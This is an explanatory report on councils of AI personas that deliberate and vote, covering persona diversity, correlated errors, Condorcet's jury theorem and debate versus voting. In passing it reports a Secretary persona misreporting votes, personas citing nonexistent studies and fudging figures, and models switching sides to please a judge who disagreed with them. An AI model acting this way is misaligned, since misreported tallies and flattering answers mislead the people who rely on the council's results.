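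Each council had five members, one for each profile on the topic, and Flechtner ran 60 deliberations with two models. The members answered the assembly's survey before and after deliberating. Starting diversity, the average distance between two members' survey answers, rose from about 7.5 without the profiles to 27.7 with them. The human assemblies in Flechtner's wider study averaged about 18.8, so the personas with profiles started further apart than the people in those assemblies.

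This is probably because the profiles exaggerate the differences between clusters. They include only the opinions that set a cluster apart, not those its members share with everyone else. The clusters were also very uneven in size. One of the five energy profiles came from a single participant out of 29, yet it received a fifth of the seats. This allocation is fine for exploring a disagreement but misrepresents public opinion.

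To judge whether the deliberation had helped, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, a measure from political science. It checks whether members who agree about the considerations also agree about the policies, to the same degree:

DRI = 1 − (2/N) Σ |ρ(C_i, C_j) − ρ(P_i, P_j)|

The sum covers all N pairs of members. C is a member's ratings of the considerations, P is the member's ranking of the policies, and ρ is the rank correlation between two members. If a council had two members, with a correlation of 0.8 on both considerations and policies, the index would be 1. If the correlation on policies were 0.3 instead, the index would be 0. Two members who disagree about everything can also score 1, so agreement alone does not raise the index.

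| Change during deliberation | Personas | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberative Reason Index | −0.058 | +0.099 |
| Agreement on considerations | +0.066 | +0.077 |
| Agreement on policies | −0.008 | +0.104 |

Only the personas' change on considerations was statistically significant. They moved closer in their reasons but stayed where they were on policies, whereas the people moved closer on both. Flechtner reads this as a sign that the models adjusted their reasons to fit their conclusions.

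The prompt is a simpler explanation for at least part of it. Each persona was told to adopt its viewpoint "consistently in both survey responses and deliberation contributions", and the profiles described which policies that viewpoint would support. A persona that kept its policy ranking was therefore following its instructions. A fairer test would be to tell each persona to hold its view at first but change its mind if it hears a good argument. A flat index also doesn't show that the personas' recommendations were worse, because the index measures consistency and these questions have no agreed answer.

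### How both results can be true

Distinct personas left first-round disagreement unchanged in one experiment and nearly quadrupled starting diversity in the other. The results are compatible because the personas specified different things. Being a Roman jurist or an anarchist doesn't imply any special view on an arithmetic question, such as how many apples are left in a basket, so the model answers from the same knowledge in either voice. Flechtner's profiles contained opinions on the subjects the survey asked about, so a change in the answers was to be expected.

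A persona therefore changes an answer mainly when the answer depends on something the persona specifies. This also fits the Reddit quarrels, where ideology mattered but social class did not. A designer can use the prompt to set how much the personas initially disagree on a question of value. Character descriptions are less effective at creating disagreement on questions of fact, where the personas may need different documents or methods to reach different answers.

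Neither experiment found that more distinct personas made a council better than one without personas. In the ladder, more varied persona descriptions never produced more varied answers. In the pilot they did, but the members made little use of the variety. A council needs initial disagreement, but producing it is easier than getting the members to use it.

### Changing two seats on an ethics panel

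The choice of personas can still affect how a council reaches its verdict. Zohny used OpenAI's o3 model to run panels of six personas, which debated how an English health service should allocate 32 ventilators among 58 patients. The personas gave opening statements, wrote rebuttals and voted by secret ballot on four policies. Option 1 lets doctors take a ventilator from a patient whose outlook worsens and give it to someone else. Option 2 ranks patients by their chances and settles ties with a weighted lottery. Option 3 allocates each ventilator once, for as long as treatment works. Option 4 gives extra points to essential workers, and no persona voted for it.

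For the second debate, Zohny replaced a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist with a deontologist, who judges actions by universal duties, and a legal arbiter.

| Persona | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Disability-rights advocate | Option 2 | Option 2 |
| Intensive care nurse | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Consequentialist | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| Virtue ethicist | Option 2 | Option 3 |
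| Catholic bioethicist | Option 2 | absent |
| Care ethicist | Option 2 | absent |
| Deontologist | absent | Option 3 |
| Legal arbiter | absent | Option 2 |

Option 2 won by four votes to two both times, but with a different majority. Three of the four personas that sat on both panels changed their votes, although the paper's abstract counts four changed positions. The consequentialist, for example, argued on the first panel that moving ventilators between patients would save six to nine more lives. On the second, it also counted the harm from lawsuits, lost public trust and staff leaving, and favoured the lottery.

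The model could have mentioned lawsuits without a legal arbiter on the panel. If including the arbiter prompted it to do so, the persona served as a reminder, which is modest but useful. Zohny says in *Press Replay on Ethics*, a Uehiro Oxford Institute blog post about the panels, that the nurse changed sides after the legal adviser explained the legal consequences.

The experiment can't establish that, because Zohny ran each panel only once, at a temperature of 0.7, and the same six personas might have voted differently on a second run. Ten debates per panel would show how often the nurse changes sides by chance. According to the blog post, the personas also sometimes cited studies that don't exist and fudged numbers about the value of years of life, so the consequentialist may have invented its calculation both times.

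### An opponent that does not oppose

Many councils include a persona whose job is to disagree. Some models can't keep up this role, even though it seems like the safest one to include.

Ricaud and Galushko ran 40 assemblies to write the fundamental rights, duties and red lines of a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. In each assembly, one model played all the parts. An Idealist, a Pragmatist, a Libertarian, a Communitarian and a Global Digital Rights Expert debated, while a neutral Secretary kept the records and drafted the constitution. Half of the assemblies also had an authoritarian opponent, the Hegemon, who could draw on three texts about authoritarian constitutions. Separately, half were set in a world closed to humans and half in one that humans could enter. The researchers ran each combination once or twice with each of six model families.

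The debaters first proposed three or four articles each without seeing the others' proposals. The Secretary combined these and removed the names. The debaters then commented on the pool, gave final arguments, and voted for or against every point in the Secretary's draft.

In the assemblies run on Mistral and Elephant Alpha, the Hegemon voted for every provision. *Can AI agents make law* rules out pressure from the debate as the main cause, because the Hegemon's blind proposals in these two families, written before it read anything from the other personas, were already indistinguishable from cooperative ones. Better rules for the debate would therefore not have fixed the persona.

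The other debaters in these families were not much more combative. The Libertarian voted against 37.2% of provisions in the Gemini assemblies, but only 3% with Mistral and none with Elephant Alpha. Perhaps these models' training to be agreeable is too strong for a persona instruction to overcome, although the experiment did not test this. Whatever the cause, a designer can't assume a persona that works on one model will work on another.

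With GLM-4.5-Air, a model from Z-AI, the Hegemon voted against 93.9% of provisions. It made no measurable difference to the constitutions' themes either. One vote out of six can't defeat anything under majority rule, so a determined opponent can affect the result only by persuading others or influencing the draft. For its opponent to matter, a council needs a rule that requires an answer to each attack, even one that few members support.

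### Arguing against one's own beliefs

An opponent often has to defend a position that the underlying model would reject. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) studied how well models do this. The researchers asked o3, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 300 questions without agreed answers, most of them moral dilemmas. They had each model answer every question five times and took its most common answer as its belief. They then reworded the questions and dropped any where a model changed its answer, leaving 145.

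The models debated each other on these questions, and each argued both sides. A weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, picked the winners. All four debaters had higher ratings when they defended what they believed. GPT-5 also compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, without knowing which side the model believed. But it rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer and more relevant. Those arguments also contained more evidence and more attacks on the other side.

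So an assigned opponent can write good objections and still lose. The judge may be part of the reason. In debates where both sides wrote simultaneously, it favoured the same answer in 84.5% of its verdicts on a question, regardless of who was arguing, so it apparently leaned towards certain answers already. If the debaters leaned the same way, the side arguing for those answers would have tended to win even with weaker arguments. Carro and colleagues did not measure the judge's beliefs, so this is only a possible explanation, but it matters for persona councils because the chair often runs on the same model as everyone else and is likely to find the opponent's case implausible for the same reasons.

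Another part of the experiment suggests that the chair's identity should stay out of the opponent's prompt. Before some debates, models read a description of a judge who disagreed with them, then chose which side to defend. They often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description.

*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, a 2001 psychology study by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared sincere dissenters with three versions of a devil's advocate, a person assigned to argue against the group. The sincere dissenters did more to stimulate good ideas in others than any of the three versions. Related experiments by Nemeth suggested that a devil's advocate can lead people to think up more arguments for what they already believe.

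Every opponent in a persona council is a devil's advocate in this sense. It is unclear whether the finding carries over, because a model reading an objection may not react to the writer's sincerity as a person would. The closest equivalent to a sincere dissenter is a persona that reaches a minority answer in the blind round without being told to disagree. That answer deserves more attention than an assigned objection, because it shows that the model can reach the position by its own reasoning.

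### Checks to run before the debate

A designer can catch most of these failures with a few dozen calls to the model, before paying for any debate.

To **compare the blind answers**, you can give the personas some questions like the real one and count how often two of them disagree, then do the same with copies of the model that have no personas, at the same temperature. If an average pair of personas disagrees on 11 questions out of 50, and an average pair of plain copies on 10, the personas have added almost no disagreement beyond chance. This comparison would have exposed the problem in the persona ladder, where the determinant rose but the disagreement did not.

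Long answers need a measure of distance, usually the distance between embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Moon and colleagues use

separation = average distance between personas − average distance within a persona

The second term comes from running each persona several times. A separation near zero means that changing the persona makes no more difference than running the same one again. On the open-ended chat questions, separation was 0.068 for random personas and 0.126 for evolved ones. Embeddings also react to style, so five personas that recommend the same thing in different styles can look quite far apart. For that reason, someone should read a sample of the answers.

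To check whether a persona changes what a model proposes, a tester can run the same prompt with and without the persona's instruction. The tester then shows both proposals and the persona's description to a person or a second model, and asks which proposal came from the persona. Random guessing would get about ten out of 20 pairs right. Mistral's Hegemon would probably have failed this test early on. Flechtner's test, in which a second model reconstructs the opinions behind a profile, is also useful, but it checks only whether the description is clear, and a model can ignore a clear description.

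One way to check that the personas disagree is to have each one vote on a list of proposals, including some it should reject and some it should accept, and count the dissenting votes. An opponent that votes for everything has failed, and one that votes against everything is not much better, because its vote is the same whether a proposal is good or bad. The count should come from the original ballots, since the Secretary in the constitutional assemblies misreported some of the votes.

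If a persona fails, the designer can add decision criteria or forbidden moves to its instruction and test it again. After several failed rewrites, it makes more sense to run that persona on a different model.

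## Why personas of one model make the same mistakes

Disagreement in the blind round helps only if the members make different mistakes. If every member gets the same question wrong, the vote is wrong too, however differently they explain their answers. How much a vote can correct therefore depends on how often the members are wrong on the same questions, and the mathematics of juries provides a way to measure that.

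### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, studied groups that choose between two options, one of them correct. His theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), assumes that every voter has the same probability of being right, that this probability is above one half, and that whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1.

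Take five voters who are each right 70% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.837

So the vote raises accuracy from 70% to 83.7%. Now suppose that half the time all five repeat a single draw, as five personas might if the same idea came first in each of their answers. A repeated draw is right 70% of the time no matter how many voices repeat it, and the majority's accuracy becomes

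0.5 × 0.837 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.768

Half of the gain has gone, although each member is exactly as accurate as before.

Keeping the personas apart doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes. Common causes can correlate votes even when the voters don't influence each other, and the Stanford Encyclopedia calls it a "tempting mistake" to think otherwise. A lying witness or a shared way of thinking can mislead twelve jurors who never speak to one another. Personas of one model share its weights, the wording of the question and any documents in the prompt, and a blind first round doesn't remove any of these common causes.

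### The effective number of voices

A short derivation shows how much this costs. Score each member 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the probability of being right is *p*, the variance of the score, a measure of how much it scatters, is v = p(1 − p). Let *r* be the average error correlation between two members, so that the covariance of their scores is rv. The variance of a sum is the sum of the variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair, and N members form N(N − 1) such pairs. The number of right votes therefore has the variance

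Nv + N(N − 1)rv = Nv[1 + (N − 1)r]

Dividing the number of right votes by N gives the share of right votes, whose variance is smaller by a factor of N²:

v[1 + (N − 1)r] / N

For M independent members, the variance of the share is just v/M. Setting the two equal gives

M = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

This is the effective number of voices. It equals N when r is 0 and falls to 1 when r is 1. In the example where five voters repeat one draw half the time, r is 0.5, so the five voters count as 1.67 voices.

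Dividing the top and bottom by N shows what happens as a council grows:

M = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/N)

Extra members shrink only the second term in the denominator. The first term stays, so M can never rise above 1/r.

| Members | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.14 | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 1.32 |
| 9 | 3.46 | 1.80 | 1.36 |
| 100 | 4.81 | 1.98 | 1.42 |
| No limit | 5.00 | 2.00 | 1.43 |

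For yes-or-no questions, a designer can calculate r, the correlation between two members' errors, from how often they disagree. If both members are right with probability p and they disagree at rate d, then r = 1 − d/(2p(1 − p)). For example, two personas that are each right 70% of the time and disagree on 11 of 50 questions have an r of 0.48. Three personas with this correlation provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

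The formula comes from survey statistics, where Leslie Kish published it in 1965 to correct for people in the same cluster giving similar answers. *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (Kaniovski, 2008) reviews jury theorists' versions of the problem. In 1989, Philip Boland modelled juries in which an opinion leader, or an outside factor such as the quality of the evidence, sways the votes. In 1992, Krishna Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusions still hold if the average correlation between votes is low enough. The correlation has to be lower for larger juries.

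### What the formula leaves out

The effective number measures redundancy, but it does not reliably predict the majority's accuracy. Kaniovski shows that many different voting patterns have the same individual accuracy and pairwise correlation, yet the majority is more accurate in some than in others. In one of his two theorems, positive correlation makes a competent jury less accurate, while in the other it has no effect.

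Voting can make a council on one model less accurate than a single sample. Suppose a model is always right on seven questions out of 13 and right 35% of the time on the other six. Its average accuracy is 70%, and the correlation between two of its samples is 0.5. The five voters who sometimes repeat one draw had the same figures, so the effective number is again 1.67. But on the six hard questions, a majority of five is right only 23.5% of the time. Overall, the majority is right 64.7% of the time, which is 5.3 points worse than a single sample, whereas voting gained 6.8 points in the first example.

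The second example is closer to how a single model behaves. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks*, point out that repeated samples are independent once the question is fixed, since each is a fresh random draw. Their correlation across questions comes from some questions being harder for the model than others:

r = Var(p_k) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

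Here p_k is the model's chance of answering question *k* correctly, and p̄ is its average over all questions. Fixing the question makes the votes independent, but on some questions most of the votes will be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this kind of tension between independence and competence.

Fortuna and Bertalanič tested this with 13 open models and teams of up to 30 samples. On grade-school maths, a single sample was right on 34.3% of the problems, and at least one of 30 was right on 54.4%. The scores are low because most of the models had to answer before reasoning. Voting closed almost none of that gap. On rough numerical estimates, such as how many of something exist in a country, averaging reduced the error by only about 6%, because about 87% of the squared error was a bias that all samples of a model shared.

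A smaller problem is that the derivation assumed that all members are equally accurate. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that when accuracies differ, the formula applies to errors rescaled to a common variance and does not directly give the variance of the raw votes. A sceptic that rejects nearly everything and an advocate that accepts nearly everything can easily have different error rates, so the effective number is best treated as approximate for personas.

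### A sceptic, an advocate and a domain expert

*More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) reports the most detailed measurements of a persona council. The council judged whether a given text supports a claim (groundedness). Its three personas all ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Chat and read the same evidence. The sceptic looked for contradictions and unsupported details, the advocate accepted paraphrases and direct inferences, and the domain expert checked whether the evidence covered every entity, quantity and relation in the claim. Each persona gave a verdict alone, then read the others' arguments and gave a second verdict. A fixed program adopted any verdict shared by at least two personas.

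Ji used 1,950 examples from six benchmarks and ran each one in all six speaking orders. The table shows how strongly each pair's errors were correlated. The last column is the formula's result for the average of the three correlations and is only an illustration.

| Benchmark | Sceptic and advocate | Sceptic and expert | Advocate and expert | Effective voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composed | 0.983 | 0.867 | 0.867 | 1.1 |
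| HaluEval | 0.790 | 0.853 | 0.925 | 1.1 |
| RAGTruth | 0.521 | 0.766 | 0.762 | 1.3 |
| VitaminC | 0.527 | 0.733 | 0.671 | 1.3 |
| SciFact | 0.375 | 0.532 | 0.888 | 1.4 |
| WiCE | 0.288 | 0.405 | 0.927 | 1.4 |
| All six pooled | 0.516 | 0.645 | 0.858 | 1.3 |

Three personas were therefore equivalent to roughly 1.3 independent voices. At the pooled average correlation of 0.673, even an unlimited number of similar personas would count as no more than 1.5. These figures call for caution because Ji does not state whether the correlations use the first verdicts or the second. If they use the second, some of the correlation may come from the personas reading one another rather than from their shared prior.

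The correlation on Composed is nearly perfect because the council's members evidently answered "not grounded" almost every time. Each item there joins four claims, and the right verdict is "grounded" only if the evidence supports all four. The council recognised just 3.8% of the grounded items. Its members were therefore wrong together on nearly all of these items, which make up half the benchmark.

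The sceptic's errors differed from the advocate's on WiCE (Wikipedia claims) and SciFact (scientific claims). A persona instruction can therefore change which mistakes a model makes, perhaps only by changing how much support the persona demands. A strict judge tends to reject good claims and a lenient one tends to accept bad ones, so their errors differ even if both have the same knowledge.

The council could gain little from this separation, because two members who are near-copies will mostly outvote a distinctive third. The advocate and the expert still made nearly the same errors, and their two votes beat the sceptic's one. The sceptic had a veto, but the program applied it only when no two members agreed.

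The second round added little. Ji used the distance between embeddings to measure how far each second-round argument was in meaning from everything in the first round. The median was 0.068, where 0 means no new content, and only one argument in twenty scored above 0.347. A small addition can still matter, such as a date that everyone overlooked. But no member could bring in new evidence, because they all had the same text.

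Compared with a single judge, the council's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points higher on VitaminC to 4.4 points lower on SciFact. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the debate, because the single judge ran on a different model, GPT-5 mini. When Ji used a reasoning model as the single judge instead, the council was 1.3 points less accurate than the judge on VitaminC.

Poorly written personas could have caused the shared errors, so Ji tested that too. An automated search used the council's failures to rewrite the personas' instructions, producing seven alternative sets. Ji then compared all eight sets on 120 items not used in the search. The best rewrite raised accuracy from 53.3% to 59.2%, a gain of seven items. The original council had abstained on all seven, which counted as errors, so the rewrite mainly made the council give a verdict more often.

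The other 49 items stayed wrong under every wording. In 40 of them, the evidence supported the claim but the council said it didn't. The best rewrite solved every item that any of the others solved, so a vote among all the versions could not have beaten it.

These 49 failures may overstate the problem. The original council scored 53.3% on these items, far below its average of roughly 74% across the six benchmarks, and Ji doesn't explain the gap. Seven rewrites from one search method are also a small sample of possible personas. Still, if wording had been the main cause, at least one rewrite should have solved an item that the best one missed.

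### Comparing different personas with identical ones

Ji's experiment had no council of three identical members, so it can't show how much the personas reduced the correlation. *Social Chain of Thought* (Coburn, Sanner and Silver, 2026) compares identical and differing personas in medical diagnosis. In its system, a model invents five specialists to suit each case, and they list possible diagnoses, debate them and vote. To isolate the effect of the personas, the paper measures the error correlation between agents with the same persona and between agents with different ones, all at the same temperature.

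| Model | Same persona | Different personas |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 0.690 | 0.648 |
| Gemma 4 MoE | 0.667 | 0.644 |

Different personas had slightly less correlated errors on both models, though the confidence intervals overlap. Coburn and colleagues call this "measurable error decorrelation", which describes the direction fairly, but the effect is tiny. For a council of five on Qwen, the effective number of voices would rise from 1.33 to 1.39.

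### Different models also err together

A council of different models only partly avoids shared mistakes, so the shared prior is not the whole problem. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the multiple-choice answers of 71 models on Stanford's Helm leaderboard and 349 on one run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong answer.

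| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement on errors, because some wrong options are more tempting to everyone. But this shared temptation is itself a common cause of errors, and a vote can't remove it. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, as did models with the same architecture.

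More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this trend, because two good models that both give the right answer count as sharing an error when the key is wrong. Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar effect in their estimation problems, where implausible reference values caused some of the apparent correlation between models.

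*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and judged whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct label. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that figure above about 2.6. The council was right on 72.0% of the pairs, compared with 71.8% for its best member alone.

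Unanimity was much weaker evidence of a correct label than it would have been if the models had erred independently. All nine models gave the same label to 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors had been independent.

Kohli also tried rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and raising the temperature to 0.5. Each change left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.18. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.94. None of these variants used personas, which Kohli says might give different results.

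People did better on the same measure. Samples of ten human labels were worth 5.8 voices on this dataset and at least 4.0 on two others. This comparison favours people, though, because the correct label was defined as the one most annotators chose, so an error that nearly all of them shared would count as correct.

A council whose members make many of the same mistakes can still do better than any one of them. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 configurations of models to check product data for online shops. It estimated that they were equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet together they outperformed every individual judge. Error correlation averaged 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so a new family added more than a new prompt did. Kohli found a much smaller difference, with 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and in each of the three most correlated pairs, the two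 models came from different companies. The benefit of changing models seems to depend on the task and the models chosen.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) compared councils of one model with councils of different models on the same tasks. Li and Hai had 28 models approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, programs and answers, collecting 174,384 votes. They measured the correlation between hidden scores that they assume lie behind the yes-or-no votes, so their figures tend to be higher than *r*. The median correlation was 1.00 for repeated samples of one model, and the average was about 0.6 for open models from different families. A majority of three samples from one model was hardly better than a single sample.

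Even 0.6 leaves a permanent error. In Li and Hai's simplest model, where all members are equally accurate and equally correlated, an infinitely large majority is still wrong with probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the hidden scores and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If each member is right 80% of the time and ρ is 0.6, the error falls from 20% to about 14% and stays there.

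The correlation between members' errors can also differ between good and bad proposals. If members tend to fail together on bad proposals in particular, their unanimous approval is weaker evidence than their average correlation suggests. A council whose members seem fairly independent on routine proposals may therefore be least reliable at catching bad ones.

### Varied wording, varied answers and varied errors

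Personas can change the wording of a council's transcript more easily than its answers or errors. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) ran simulated social networks in which several models played personas taken from real accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. From word use alone, a classifier identified the underlying model 92% of the time and the persona 33% of the time, which is 14 times the rate expected from guessing. Personas therefore clearly affect style, but a difference in style doesn't by itself make their errors differ.

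Answers can vary without the errors becoming more independent. If the right answer is 400 and three members say 380, 410 and 500, they all disagree and are all wrong. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured variety and independence of errors separately on maths problems with free numerical answers, using teams of up to 30 copies of a small Qwen model. When each copy revised its answer without seeing the others, the variety of answers kept growing with team size, and 30 copies produced as much variety as about six independent ones. But the effective number of independent copies, when measured by which copies were right and which were wrong, soon stopped growing.

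A vote can correct a mistake only when the members' errors vary, so that some members are right where others are wrong. A low correlation between their errors makes this more common, but it doesn't guarantee that the members who are right outnumber those who are wrong.

Varied answers are more useful when the task is to produce a list. With Qwen-2.5-32B, Coburn and colleagues' five specialists found 60.7% of the correct diagnoses, compared with 53.1% for one ordinary answer and 53.7% for a majority vote over 35 samples. The specialists' errors were highly correlated, but any one specialist could add a diagnosis to the shared list, where the others could recognise it as plausible. The council's lists were longer, however, and on five of the eight models tested a smaller share of its diagnoses was correct. The researchers also did not run the full process with five identical personas, so the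 gain may come more from the shared list than from the specialists' roles.

Measuring error correlation requires questions with known answers, and Kohli's estimate stabilized only after about 200 of them. Nobody can do this for a question like whether an assistant should report an employee. A designer can measure the correlation on related factual questions, such as what the company's policy permits, but has to assume that it is similar for the judgment itself.

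## What happens when the personas read one another

When members share most of their mistakes, a vote can correct few of them. Debate could correct more, since a good objection can lead a member to give up a wrong answer, but it could also do worse than a vote if members give up right answers after reading several wrong ones. Researchers have studied this mostly with copies of one model that had no personas, so the results describe how a model reacts to other members' text in general. They don't show whether a lawyer persona and a nurse persona would react the same way.

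### Why similar members settle on the majority view

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), explain the pull of the majority with a simple theory of how a model writes. The model first infers a concept, the idea behind the text it has read, and then writes a reply that expresses it. One of their questions is whether Abraham Lincoln wrote the letter in the film *Saving Private Ryan*, and the concept there is the scene with the letter. The theory assumes that the concept carries everything. Once the model has settled on one, the wording of the question and of the other replies no longer affects what it writes. From this they derive

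P(reply | question, z_1 … z_n) ∝ Σ_θ P(reply | θ) P(question | θ) P(θ) × Π_j P(z_j | θ)

where θ is a concept and z_1 to z_n are the replies from the previous round. The terms before the multiplication sign describe what the model would write alone. The product after it adjusts the weight of each concept by how well the concept fits every reply in the debate.

Suppose a model on its own gives the right concept odds of 3 to 1 over a wrong one, and each reply fits the concept it expresses twice as well as it fits the other. The model then reads four wrong replies and one right one. The four wrong replies multiply the wrong concept's side of the odds by 16, and the right reply multiplies the other side by 2. The odds become 6 to 16, so the model will probably give the wrong answer.

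Estornell and Liu prove three results about this process. As the number of similar replies grows without limit, the next reply comes to depend only on the concept they share, not on the question. As the number of identical members grows, the chance that a round changes the leading concept falls to zero. Finally, the more members share a misconception, the less accurate the debate is on average. A misconception is a wrong concept that, by a model's estimate, explains most questions of some kind better than the right one does.

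The first two results describe limits, so they don't show how strong the pull is among four personas. The third matters more for a persona council because it requires only a shared mistake, not identical members, and personas of one model share many mistakes. The theory's formula also treats each reply as a separate piece of evidence, which assumes that models don't discount replies from the same source. A careful reader would discount them, because by the effective-number formula five replies from one model are worth far less than five separate pieces of evidence.

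To test how strongly a model follows the majority, Estornell and Liu showed it 11 earlier replies and varied how many gave the same randomly chosen answer. The more replies gave that answer, the more likely the model was to repeat it. They used GPT-3.5, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral, all now old models. Following the majority can help when the majority is usually right. Across four sets of questions, debate among six copies of a model beat a single copy in 15 of 16 comparisons, although they didn't compare debate with a vote on the opening answers.

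### Debate as a fair game

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) go further in *Debate or Vote*, arguing that a round of debate leaves a member's chance of being right unchanged on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The standard example is a gambler's money in a fair game, which rises or falls with each bet but whose expected value after the next bet equals its current value.

In their model, each member gives every possible answer a weight and draws an answer with probability proportional to its weight. (Formally, the member first draws the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, but this doesn't change the chance of any single answer.) After reading a round of answers, the member adds 1 to an answer's weight for each time it saw that answer.

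For example, in a council with three members and two possible answers, each member starts with a weight of 3 on the right answer and 2 on the wrong one, so it is right 60% of the time. Each member then reads all three answers, including its own, and its total weight rises from 5 to 8.

| Right answers in the round | Probability | New chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.064 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
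| 1 | 0.288 | 4/8 = 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.216 | 6/8 = 0.750 |

Multiplying the last two columns in each row and adding the products gives 0.024 + 0.144 + 0.270 + 0.162 = 0.600. A member's chance of being right may rise or fall during the round, but the average is still 60%.

The debate makes the vote slightly less accurate. A majority of the three is right 64.8% of the time before the debate and 64.2% afterwards, because the members have all moved in the same direction and are more likely to be wrong together. With starting weights of 0.3 and 0.2, which make the members easier to sway, each is still right 60% of the time on average, but the majority is right only 61.9% of the time after the debate.

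The theorem requires each member's chance of being right to equal the average chance among the members it reads. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition, but personas that start with different views may not, though Choi and colleagues extend the result to a measure of the whole group.

The more questionable assumption is that members count answers and ignore the reasons for them. If right answers tend to come with better arguments, and members can recognise those arguments, each round should tend to move members towards the right answer. The theorem rules this out by assumption, so only experiments can show whether it happens in real debates.

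In Choi and colleagues' experiments, the average accuracy of five agents barely changed from round to round, as the theory predicts. Across seven sets of questions, a vote on Qwen2.5-7B's first answers was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best form of debate. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 72.4% and 69.9%.

One of the tests did use roles. On grade-school maths, an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer scored 93.7% by voting on their opening answers. When they all read one another's answers, the score fell to 80.3% after two rounds of debate and 74.3% after five. The two-round score is about what the theory predicts if the members converge completely, since a single persona averaged 80.5%. The five-round score is lower than the theory can easily explain. On medical exam questions, a panel that included a doctor and a psychologist scored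 slightly higher with debate (84.2%) than with a vote (82.4%). Roles may help more when they suit the subject, but a gap that small could be due to chance.

Cut-off replies may explain part of the losses. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Convinced Whom?* that this protocol's limit of 512 tokens per reply stopped a newer Qwen model before its final answer in 28% to 50% of cases. An unfinished reply counts as a wrong answer.

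### Debate compared with a second look

Batra and colleagues raised the limit to 2,048 tokens. They also compared debate with a reflection control, in which each member reconsiders its own answer for the same number of rounds without seeing the others' answers. They added this control because a member may change its answer simply from having another chance to think. In the expense-fraud example, the sceptic moved from "unclear" to asking the employee first, and it might have done so without reading the other members' answers.

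The study used 2,400 questions, split equally among knowledge and reasoning, moral and political values, and requests that a model might have to refuse. Of these, 1,700 have a reference answer. Three copies of the same model, none with a persona, answered alone and then debated for three rounds, or for twelve rounds on a subset of 600 questions. The models tested were Qwen3.5-9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 E4B, which are all open and have 8 to 10 billion parameters.

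| Result after three rounds | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, debate minus opening vote | +1.2 points | +0.5 points | +1.2 points |
| Unanimous wrong answers, debate minus reflection | +3.1 points | +7.4 points | +3.6 points |

Llama's gain in accuracy is too small to distinguish from zero. These comparisons leave out numeric answers and any question where the program couldn't read one of the answers. Including the questions with unreadable answers would have raised the apparent gain to about three points, because unreadable answers were most common in the opening round and would have counted against the vote. Small gains from debate reported in other studies may be inflated in the same way.

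Debate clearly beat reflection on Llama, because Llama became less accurate when it reconsidered alone. The difference was inconclusive on Qwen and Gemma.

Some of the increase in unanimous errors is automatic, because debate makes members agree more often on wrong answers as well as right ones. When a 2–1 vote for a wrong answer becomes 3–0, the council's verdict doesn't change, but the reader loses the one sign that it might be wrong. When the opening majority was wrong, Qwen's and Llama's debates ended with all three copies giving that same wrong answer 76% of the time, compared with 54% and 43% under reflection.

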